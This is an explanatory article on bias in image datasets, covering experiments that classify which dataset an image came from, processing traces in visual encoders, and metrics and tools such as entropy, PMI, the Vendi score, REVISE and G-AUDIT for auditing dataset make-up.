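Liu and He repeated the test on web-scale datasets, choosing general pre-training collections that they expected to be hard to tell apart. Their main test used YFCC, Conceptual Captions (CC) and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. Given a single image, the network identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The 2011 program, which used hand-designed descriptors and twelve datasets, was right 39% of the time.

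Telling the collections apart did not require a large or modern network. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 77.8%. A network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the main one, scored 72.4%.

People found the task hard. Liu and He asked 20 volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, to classify 100 images each. The volunteers could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, but they averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two got more than half right. The 14 who had done research in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some noticed useful clues, such as DataComp's white backgrounds. Others relied on clues such as the presence of people, who appear in all three datasets.

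Liu and He then added WIT, LAION and ImageNet and tested all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from the six. Accuracy was between 62.8% and 72.1% for the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, and above 80% for the other 16. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, and the makers of both kept images that matched their captions according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together. The two are hard to tell apart because they have similar origins, so the lower accuracy is not evidence that either resembles the world.

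Even a careful copy of a dataset can be distinguished from the original. ImageNetV2 is a 2019 attempt to repeat the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation images. After training on only 8,000 images from each, a classifier could tell the two apart with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. By the formula above, the TV between them is at least about 0.64. That is surprisingly large given how alike the images look to people, and the score doesn't show what the differences are.

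### Ruling out memory and simple traces

To check that the network wasn't just memorising its training images, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. The network could learn which sample each training image belonged to when each sample had 10,000 images or fewer, but it failed at 100,000, and on new images it never did better than chance. With the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. The network was evidently learning patterns that many images in a dataset share.

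Those patterns might still be low-level artefacts, such as traces of compression. To test this, Liu and He damaged all the training and test images in several ways, training a new network each time. Accuracy was 80.2% with strongly distorted colours, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.1% with heavy blurring. It was 78.4% when they reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

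They also checked whether the dataset classifier had learned anything about what images depict, using a common method called a linear probe. In a linear probe, the researcher freezes a trained network, feeds it images and trains only a simple classifier on the numbers it produces. If the simple classifier does well, those numbers must already have contained the information in an accessible form. A probe on the dataset classifier sorted ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories with 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random settings. Training the dataset classifier on all six datasets raised the probe's accuracy to 34.8%. Networks designed to learn general features reach 68% to 77%, so the dataset classifier had learned something about content, but not much.

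Being able to tell datasets apart doesn't show that their differences matter for anything else. To test whether they do, Liu and He adapted the cross-dataset test. These collections have no shared labels such as "car", so they used a task without labels, in which a network has to match two altered versions of the same image. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best, meaning it had the lowest loss. On YFCC, for example, the loss was 1.76 for the network trained on YFCC, 1.97 for the one trained on CC and 2.33 for the one trained on LAION.

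The gaps depend a lot on the task. When the networks instead had to fill in hidden parts of images, the losses on YFCC ranged only from 0.419 to 0.429, and the LAION network matched the DataComp network on DataComp's own images to three decimal places. It is also unclear how a difference in loss would affect someone using the model.

### Taking the images apart

Zeng and colleagues tried to find out which differences the classifier was using. They kept YFCC, CC and DataComp, replaced every image with a version that preserved only some of its information, and trained a new classifier on the altered images. Altering an image in a fixed way can't add information about which dataset it came from, so each score is a minimum for how accurately the original images could be classified. A classifier trained on the unaltered images scored 82.0%, slightly less than in Liu and He's test because it was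 trained for less time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of how far away everything is | 73.1% |
| Map labelling each region, such as "sky" or "wall" | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
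| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New image generated from the sentence | 58.1% |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in what they depict. A model called LLaVA wrote them, and a separate text model predicted which dataset each caption came from using the words alone. Captions can't preserve pixel-level traces of resizing. Image quality might still affect LLaVA's wording, for instance if it calls a poor-quality image "blurry" or "vintage", but it is hard to see how that could account for accuracy 30 points above chance. When Zeng and colleagues generated new images from the captions, using the same image generator for all three datasets, a classifier still identified the source dataset with 58.1% accuracy.

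The maps and outlines are weaker evidence. Neural networks generated most of them from the original images, and a small, blurry original may produce a less detailed map. The high score for outlines therefore doesn't establish that object shapes differ between the datasets.

Other results suggest that the classifier relies heavily on local detail. Zeng and colleagues cut the images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, which destroys the layout of a scene. The classifier's accuracy fell by only a point or two. It could be relying on textures, such as fur and fabric, or on traces of processing.

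The table doesn't show what share of the result comes from content, because the clues overlap. Captions reach 30.5 of the 48.7 points above chance, or about 63%, but shares like this can't be added together. In a follow-up test, a classifier scored 61.5% with labelled boxes alone, 73.1% with outlines alone and 73.1% with both. An outdoor photograph, for example, contains trees, has a distant background and is fairly dark, and a classifier could use any one of these to guess YFCC.

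Zeng and colleagues used object-recognition models and caption summaries to describe what the datasets contain. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, more groups of people and more kinds of object per image. DataComp has more products, logos and plain white backgrounds. CC falls somewhere in between, with many rooms and items of clothing. The researchers attribute much of this to how the images were collected. People upload holiday and family photographs to Flickr, whereas web pages are full of advertisements. DataComp's makers also kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object.

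Models can reproduce these differences in their output. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator from scratch on each dataset, then used a classifier to predict which generator had made each image. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time.

### The size of the original image

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, published in April 2026, Amir Hossein Saleknia and Mohammad Sabokrou argue that Liu and He overlooked an important low-level trace, the size of the original images, which differs between datasets. For example, DataComp has many images about 100 pixels across, while images around 640 pixels across are more common in CC.

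Liu and He took image size into account. At test time they scaled each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cut a 224 by 224 square from the middle, so the network never received the original dimensions. But a thumbnail looks soft when enlarged, while a large photograph stays crisp when shrunk. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that networks use such differences to infer the original size and, from that, guess the dataset. Changing the colours or adding noise wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

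The researchers trained three networks of different designs to tell the same three datasets apart, and their accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 86.5%. The networks made similar mistakes, mostly on images whose original sizes were common in more than one dataset. That fits the researchers' explanation, but it's only a correlation, so they ran several experiments to test it.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers gave the trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were 100 pixels across, the three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, the networks assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. The networks had clearly learned to associate image size with particular datasets. But the textures contained no other useful cues, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight the networks give to size when an image also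 contains a beach or a coffee mug.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to weaken the trace by shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68% and 72%, which is still about twice the chance level. Some of the drop must come from losing real detail. Liu and He had shrunk their images further, to 64 by 64, and still got 78.4%, though they had a hundred times as many training images.

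In a third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks only on the detail that resizing removes. They shrank a copy of each image to 224 by 224, enlarged it to the original size and subtracted it from the original. The networks scored 88% to 89% on these leftovers, slightly more than on the full images. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as evidence that resizing creates a fingerprint for each dataset. But the leftovers consist of fine detail from the photograph, including the edges of whatever it shows, so they still contain some of its content. They also make the original size easier to detect than in an ordinary image, so a high score on them doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary images depend on that size.

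The two sides also disagree about why more training images improve accuracy. Liu and He took the improvement as a sign that the network was learning about content. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that a larger sample lets the network learn the image sizes in each dataset more exactly. But their own measurements show that 2,000 images from CC are enough to reproduce its distribution of sizes almost perfectly, and Liu and He's accuracy was still rising between 100,000 and a million images. A network may need many more images to learn to detect size from faint traces, but nobody has shown that.

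These experiments leave little doubt that networks can detect an image's original size and that some of the 84.7% accuracy depends on it. Training and testing only on images of the same original size would be more informative.

### Grouping images without labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different test, meant to measure only differences in content. They used a network called DINOv2 to describe each image as a list of numbers, which they then reduced to 20 numbers. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images to produce similar descriptions of different crops and recolourings of the same picture, which should make it less sensitive to low-level traces. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorted the images into three groups by similarity, without any information about which dataset each image came from. Finally, they matched the three groups to the three datasets in the way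 that gave the most correct answers.

The accuracy was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better, and the match between groups and datasets stayed weak for every number of groups from two to ten. The same method recovered the categories of CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, with 82% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than dataset classification suggests.

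The conclusion doesn't follow, because an algorithm of this kind groups images by whatever varies most, and that need not be what distinguishes the datasets. Suppose half the images in each of two datasets show people, and this is the most obvious division. If the algorithm is set to form two groups, it will separate people from everything else and score 50%, the chance level. But if 70% of the images in one dataset and 40% in the other are outdoor scenes, a classifier can still identify the source dataset with 65% accuracy from content alone.

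CIFAR-10 is a poor comparison for the same reason. Frogs and lorries are separate categories that look quite different, whereas YFCC and DataComp both contain beaches and coffee mugs in different proportions. Their images can't form two separate groups, even if those proportions differ greatly. Guessing an image's dataset from the group it falls into is also only one way to classify the image. Like any other classifier's score, 46.95% is a minimum for how different the datasets are, and a fairly weak one.

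The same DINOv2 features contain more information than the grouping revealed. Saleknia and Sabokrou reached 66.9% accuracy on the three datasets with a linear probe, and 85.7% when they also retrained part of the network. On five datasets, where chance is 20%, accuracy was 48.9% with the probe and 31.5% with the grouping.

They have good reason not to attribute the whole 66.9% to content. They took images from DataComp and made a sharper, larger copy of each with a program that adds plausible detail. The copies depict the same things as the originals, so a measure of content alone should not be able to tell them apart. A linear probe on DINOv2's features told copies from originals with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The features therefore retain traces of resolution that the probe can use.

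The grouping method scored 50.01% on these pairs, which Saleknia and Sabokrou treat as a strength. The score does show that the method is not affected by this particular trace. But an original and its copy are so alike that they will nearly always fall into the same group, and if they always do, the score has to be 50%. The method would fail to detect a subtle difference in content just as easily.

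The captions avoid most of the problem with the probe. Their 63.8% sets a much higher minimum for differences in content than the grouping does, and it is close to the probe's 66.9%. Part of the full 84.7% surely comes from image size and other traces, but the datasets also differ a good deal in what their images show.

Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that some difference in content remains. They used CLIP to sort the images that their method had grouped correctly into themes. Among these, people, interiors and clothing made up 86% of the CC images, commercial pictures 84% of the DataComp images and outdoor scenes 86% of the YFCC images. These figures exaggerate the contrast between the datasets, because an image counts as correctly grouped only if it resembles the other images in its group. The themes broadly match those of Zeng and colleagues, except that their study found groups of people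 especially common in YFCC.

A tiny network beats experts at the task, which Saleknia and Sabokrou see as a sign that the network isn't using content. That may well be true of a network with only 7,000 parameters, which can't recognise very much. But people's low scores don't show that content is uninformative. The text model that scored 63.8% also beat the volunteers comfortably, and it worked only from descriptions of content. It had trained on many captions from all three datasets, so it could learn slight differences in frequency that nobody would notice from browsing. The language model GPT-4o, given just 120 long captions from each dataset, scored 52.9%.

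Some differences are hard to assign to either side of this argument. YFCC's images are darker on average than those in the other collections, partly because of what people photograph and partly because of how they photograph it. The white background in a shop's photo is both a choice of style and part of what the picture shows.

### Hospitals and their X-rays

Low-level artefacts seem to play a larger part in medical images. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran the test on four well-known collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one from Spain. All the images are greyscale frontal views of the chest, so scenes and objects such as beaches or coffee mugs can't reveal which dataset an image came from.

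Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each collection and tried to remove the obvious clues. They saved all the files in the same format, with the same compression and size, and adjusted each image to the same average brightness and contrast. They cropped the images to the area around the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where hospitals often place markers. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. Their best network still scored 99.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

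They then altered the images, as Zeng and colleagues had:

| What the classifier received | Score (chance 25%) |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Image cut into squares and shuffled | 97.8% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Filled-in shapes of the organs | 86.6% |
| All the pixels in random order | 62.5% |

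Shuffling squares hardly changed the score, so the network didn't need the positions of structures in the chest. Shuffling individual pixels also destroys texture and leaves only the mix of grey levels, but the network still scored 62.5%, far above chance. Dack and Dai conclude that grey levels and texture drive the result and that anatomy is "largely irrelevant".

The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A classifier given only outlines of organs scores 88.6%, so the outlines must differ between collections in anatomy, or at least in framing. One difference may be the size of the left lung, which Dack and Dai found takes up 16.8% of the average image in the Spanish collection and between 12.2% and 13.6% in the American ones. Different patients could cause this, but so could their distance from the machine or the way the film was cropped.

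Saving all the files in one format also can't undo earlier processing. Two of the four collections came as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and the other two as PNG files, which don't, so their histories still differ after the PNG files are converted to JPEG. Hospitals also use different machines and settings. Randomly altering brightness, sharpness and texture during training to hide such traces had little effect, and even the strongest combination left the score at 96%.

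### When a trace of processing does harm

If a network can tell two datasets apart only by their compression, whether their bias is harmless depends on what else correlates with the compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied this in 47 visual encoders, networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

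Ramos and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in ways that are often too slight to see, then trained linear probes to detect the changes. With encoders trained on images and captions together, such as CLIP, the probes could identify the compression level, the sharpening and the amount of resizing more than 80% of the time. Chance is 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images alone, generally retained the least information about the changes.

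Encoders also retain information about which camera took a photograph. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with metadata on how they were taken, and covered the central 95% of each image to hide what it showed. Probes on the CLIP-like encoders could still identify the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

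To see whether this affects ordinary tasks, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder then had to match one photograph to its partner in a collection. Some encoders were almost perfect when all the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera. When the others came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph, success could fall below 85%. The encoders sometimes represented a different scene from the same type of camera as more similar than the same scene from the other type.

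Ramos and colleagues also tested when such traces reduce accuracy. They assigned each test image the category of the most similar training images. When they processed the training images at random, so that compression was unrelated to category, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the images had the same processing. When they gave the wrong categories the same processing as the test image and the right category a different one, accuracy dropped sharply for the CLIP-like encoders. When they did the reverse, the trace improved accuracy.

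A collection assembled from several sources can easily create such a link. If most of its mugs come from shop websites that compress their images heavily, and most of its dogs come from personal photographs, compression becomes a clue to the category. A model could then do well on test images from the same collection but misclassify a heavily compressed picture of a dog. The same risk applies to the chest X-rays, because a network can identify their source almost perfectly.

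The difference between encoders may come from how they were trained. Self-supervised training usually crops, blurs and recolours the images heavily, while CLIP-like training mostly doesn't. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-like model with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations reduced the traces. They could not establish the cause for the large public encoders, because retraining those is expensive and their makers often keep the training data private.

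## Measuring the make-up of a single dataset

Dataset classification needs at least two datasets and can't reveal a gap they share. Another approach is to count what a single dataset contains. Most measures of this kind assign each item to a group, such as a country, an age band or a kind of object, and then work from the group sizes.

### Choosing a reference population

The simplest measure is the representation ratio of a group g:

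share of g in the dataset / share of g in the reference population

A ratio of 1 means the group has its proportionate share, and 0.5 means it has half that share. The ratio depends on the reference population. Suppose 8% of the people in an image collection come from a region that has 16% of the world's population, 8% of internet users and 4% of the customers of the service that will use the model. The region's ratio is 0.5 against the world population (under-represented), 1 against internet users (proportionate) and 2 against customers (over-represented).

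Each reference corresponds to a different target population, so none is correct for every purpose. A company's current customers can be a misleading reference, since a service that works badly in a region may have few customers there.

Some researchers compare a dataset with equal shares for each group instead of with a real population. *Unmasking LAION-5B* compares the share of White faces in that collection, between 50% and 60%, with a balanced baseline of 16%, or about one in six. By that standard, even a perfect random sample of humanity would be biased, because racial groups differ in size.

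In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They found that ovens and refrigerators appear there less often than the median kind of object, but about twice as often as the average appliance.

A collection meant to cover the whole visual world has no reference to compare it with. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) points out that any stand-in would be another dataset, which could also be biased.

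### How many groups, and how evenly

Other measures summarise all the groups in one number and need no reference population. The best known is Shannon entropy. If p_g is the share of group g,

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g

Shannon entropy, H, is 0 when every item belongs to one group and largest when all groups are the same size. Most people find its units hard to interpret, so Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, prefer the effective number of groups, e^H, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. For k groups of equal size, e^H equals k.

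Take a dataset with four groups, whose shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%:

H = −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587

e^0.587 ≈ 1.8

The dataset has four groups but is only as diverse as one with slightly fewer than two equal groups. Other measures describe the same shares differently:

| Measure | Formula | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Number of groups present | 4 | A group with one member counts in full |
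| Largest share | max p_g | 0.85 | How the rest divides |
| Imbalance ratio | Largest group / smallest group | 17 | Every group in between |
| Effective number | e^H | 1.8 | Which group is the large one |
| Evenness | H / ln(richness) | 0.42 | How many groups there are |
| Simpson's reciprocal | 1 / Σ p_g² | 1.37 | Which group is the large one |

The effective number is 1.8 whichever group has the 85%, but it does depend on how the groups are defined. Splitting the largest group into five regional groups of 17% each raises the effective number to 7.1, although the images haven't changed.

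Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied these measures to 20 datasets of facial expressions. Apart from richness and the imbalance ratio, the measures mostly ranked the datasets in a similar order. The imbalance ratio gave some absurd results. For example, JAFFE, which contains only Japanese women, came out as perfectly balanced by gender, because its largest gender group is also its smallest. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend the effective number or Simpson's reciprocal, plus a measure of evenness.

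### Which groups go with which labels

Stereotypical bias, where the mix of groups differs between labels, calls for a different kind of measure. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a group g and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(g, y) = ln( p_gy / (p_g × p_y) )

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 70% of the women are labelled "happy" and 70% of the men "angry", so happy women make up 0.35 of the dataset. With only these two labels, half of the people are happy, so happy women would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if gender and expression were unrelated. The ratio of 0.35 to 0.25 is 1.4, and the PMI is ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative one means the pair is rarer than expected.

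PMI has trouble with rare combinations. Researchers often rescale it to run from −1 to 1, by dividing it by −ln p_gy. In one of the facial-expression datasets, no one over 70 had the label "disgust", which gave the lowest possible score, −1. Very few people over 70 had the label "fear", but that pair scored only −0.22. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues prefer a measure called Ducher's Z, which divides the gap between the actual and expected share by the largest gap possible. For a pair that is more common than expected,

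Z = (p_gy − p_g × p_y) / (min(p_g, p_y) − p_g × p_y)

For the happy women this is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The two pairs involving people over 70 scored −1 and −0.9, which is more sensible.

To summarise a whole table of groups and labels in one number, they recommend Cramér's V:

V = √( (χ² / n) / (the smaller of the number of groups and the number of labels, minus 1) )

In this formula, n is the number of items. To get χ², take the squared gap between the actual and expected count in each cell, divide it by the expected count, and add up the results for all cells. V runs from 0 to 1 and is also 0.4 in the example. None of these association measures shows whether a group is scarce. A dataset of 10 women and 1,990 men would score 0 if both groups had the same mix of labels.

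### Diversity without groups

Many collections have no group labels to count. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, uses the similarity between items instead. The user chooses a function that gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two with nothing in common. The similarities between all n items form an n by n table, or matrix. Dividing it by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λ_n, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score applies the formula for the effective number to them:

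Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Two items with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. A red square and a red circle might have a similarity of 0.5 because they share a colour, which gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75.

The score is closely related to the effective number, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains. If items have a similarity of 1 to items in their own group and 0 to all others, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares, so the dataset with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5% again scores 1.8.

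In practice, the similarity usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each item, and the choice of network determines what the score measures. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They made the sets increasingly diverse in one respect at a time, by adding topics, making the topics more equal in size or choosing topics from more fields, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy. The measures couldn't track topic diversity when they used an embedding that captures writing style.

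No measure responded to only one of the three changes, so a rise in the Vendi score doesn't show what has become more diverse. The score also doesn't compare the dataset with a reference population. A varied collection of irrelevant pictures could score higher than a good collection, and Friedman and Dieng advise using a measure of quality alongside it.

### Running REVISE on an image dataset

REVISE, a free tool built by Wang and colleagues, combines many such counts for image datasets. The user converts the dataset to a standard format and supplies whatever annotations exist, such as object labels, perceived gender or skin tone, and place names or coordinates.

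The program then adds its own labels. It sorts objects into broader categories by comparing the meanings of their names, and people judged the category appropriate for 44 of 50 labels. It also uses a scene classifier to assign each image to one of 16 broad scene types. Wang and colleagues avoided finer types because even the best classifier's top prediction, out of 365 scenes, was right only 55% of the time.

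For each kind of object, REVISE reports how often it appears, how much of the image it fills, what appears with it and how varied its surroundings are. It sorts all objects by size into five equal groups, so a typical kind of object would have about 20% in each. In COCO, 77% of airplanes are in the largest size group, because few of the photographs show planes in the sky. REVISE also flags objects with two conflicting labels, such as "bagel" and "doughnut".

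For people, it compares how large and how central each group is in the images, and which scenes and objects accompany it. It also estimates how far a person is from an object:

distance = distance between their centres / √(area of person × area of object)

In Open Images, a collection of photographs from Flickr, men and women appear with organs about equally often, but the men tend to be closer to the instrument because they are more often playing it. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) would miss this difference because it is based only on how often things appear together. Distance is only a rough guide to whether someone is using an object. In a check on six kinds of object, it distinguished users from non-users with 67% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

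To measure geographic make-up, REVISE maps a dataset's images and can combine the map with outside data such as population or income. In New York driving videos, richer areas had more images per square mile, which might just reflect denser roads. In this case, the pattern also held for images per resident.

Finally, the program suggests what to collect. To find images in which airplanes appear smaller, it might propose searching for "airplane and surfboard", since planes photographed with surfboards tend to be far away. It also balances added variety against the effort of finding images. Pictures of furniture on snow would add the most variety to COCO's furniture images, but they are rare, so it is better to search for furniture at outdoor sports fields. The user must decide which patterns are problems.

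REVISE can analyse only what a person or a model has labelled. If wheelchairs aren't labelled, it can't show that a dataset has none. To get around this, *GELDA* (2023) uses a language model to propose attributes to check and vision models to label them, but the audit then depends on the accuracy of those models.

### Which attributes a medical model could exploit

A skew is most harmful when a model can use it as a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. Images from the cancer clinic often include a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer and then misjudge a phone photograph without one.

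In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced G-AUDIT, an audit designed to find such risks before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It extends an earlier method for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023). Whitehead reported on G-AUDIT in a July 2026 news article, *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI*.

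A shortcut has to meet two conditions. The attribute must carry information about the label, which Drenkow and colleagues call utility, and a model must be able to recognise the attribute from its input, which they call detectability. Utility is based on the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | A) is the average entropy that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose half the images show cancer, and rulers appear in 80% of the cancer images and 20% of the others. H(Y) is 0.693 and H(Y | A) is 0.500, so knowing whether an image contains a ruler removes about 28% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by luck.

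To measure detectability, the researchers split the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute from the image, and apply it to the part they left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

If the disease itself changes the image, a network might recognise cancer and so guess that a ruler is likely. To prevent this, the researchers train a separate network on the images for each diagnosis. They don't do this when the label depends on the input instead, because splitting the data by label could then create a false link. For example, if injury and disease can each kill, then among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, even if the two are unrelated in general.

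The researchers tried the method on ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 skin images, leaving out any with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are probably proxies for the clinic or camera. The researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but networks could still predict the original height, much as Saleknia and Sabokrou found with web images.

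To test how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect a model, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis during training, and reversed the match in the test. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. When the mark's utility equalled that of the real attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was always visible and the link was fully reversed.

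In hospital notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. This doesn't rule out unequal results by race or sex, because all the obstetrics patients in that dataset were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

G-AUDIT covers only attributes that someone has recorded, which in the skin audit didn't include rulers. An expert also has to review high scores, because a real symptom is both useful and detectable and so scores high too. The skin-colour result of 0.000 doesn't show that the dataset serves all patients well. An attribute can't give more information about the label than its own entropy, which is close to zero if nearly all patients have similar skin. A dataset with hardly any dark-skinned patients would therefore score close to zero for skin colour, even if a model trained on it performed poorly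 on them.

### Claims of diversity and datasheets

Dataset makers often claim diversity without measuring it. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. The makers of only 52.9% of these datasets explicitly justified the need for diverse data, and many never defined "diverse". Definitions also varied. Among datasets presented as having diverse weather, one used nine weather categories and another used three. The makers of 48.5% tested a new model's performance, but performance may improve because of a shortcut rather than more diverse data.

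Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset makers follow a procedure from the social sciences: define the kind of diversity they want, choose something observable to measure it by, check that repeating the collection gives similar results, and check that the measurements match the definition. The advice is sensible, though following it takes time. Their review stops in September 2022 and covers only papers with words like "diverse" or "bias" in the abstract, so its percentages don't apply to datasets in general.

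A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers record such decisions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, basing it on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The makers answer questions about why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. For example, if the dataset is a sample of something larger, they should say whether it is representative and how they checked.

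Some large datasets have a datasheet, including Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images. Zhao and colleagues praise its documentation but note that it omits the instructions given to photographers. Their review of other datasets suggests that documentation was still patchy four years after datasheets were proposed. Of 21 datasets that people had recorded in the real world, 13 lacked details of where and when, or by whom, the data was recorded. About three-quarters of the 135 datasets they reviewed came without a discussion of the limitations of the methods used. This is indirect evidence about datasheets, because a datasheet may contain what a paper leaves out. Wang and colleagues point out that even a complete datasheet is limited, because the people who write it can't warn of biases they haven't noticed.

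### Labels that someone had to guess

People in web photographs have rarely told a dataset's makers their race or gender, so someone has to guess. For COCO, researchers took gender from the captions, counting an image as male if a caption mentioned a man and none mentioned a woman. For FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces from Flickr, outside annotators chose from seven racial groups and two genders. Researchers trained a classifier on those choices, and others use it to label datasets that lack this information. The classifier's reported 94% accuracy on gender is its rate of agreement with the annotators, whose choices may differ from how the people in the photographs identify themselves.

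Dominguez-Catena and colleagues accept that these categories leave many people out, but argue that apparent categories are the relevant ones because a model given only an image of a face can discriminate only by apparent race or gender. This argument is reasonable for studying how such a model treats faces, but weaker for counting who is in a dataset.

For image datasets, it is often impossible to tell how much annotators disagreed. Zhao and colleagues found statistics on agreement for some of the text datasets but for none of the image datasets. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

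κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each label 90% of people as male would agree 82% of the time by chance alone, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. Wang and colleagues looked at people who were very small in the image or whose faces a detector couldn't find. Among those with a gender label, 77% in COCO and 69% in a sample from Open Images were labelled male. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators seem to default to "male". This is likely, although nobody knows how many of these people were men.

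Errors distort small groups most. Suppose a classifier recognises a fraction s of a group's members and wrongly adds a fraction f of everyone else. If the group's true share is p, its measured share is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

If labeling correctly identifies 90% of a group's members (s) but wrongly includes 10% of everyone else (f), a group that makes up 5% of a dataset appears to make up 14% (4.5% + 9.5%). The count nearly triples, and about two-thirds of the people in it don't belong to the group. A group that makes up 50% of the dataset would still appear to make up 50%. Such errors can therefore hide the underrepresentation that an audit is meant to find.

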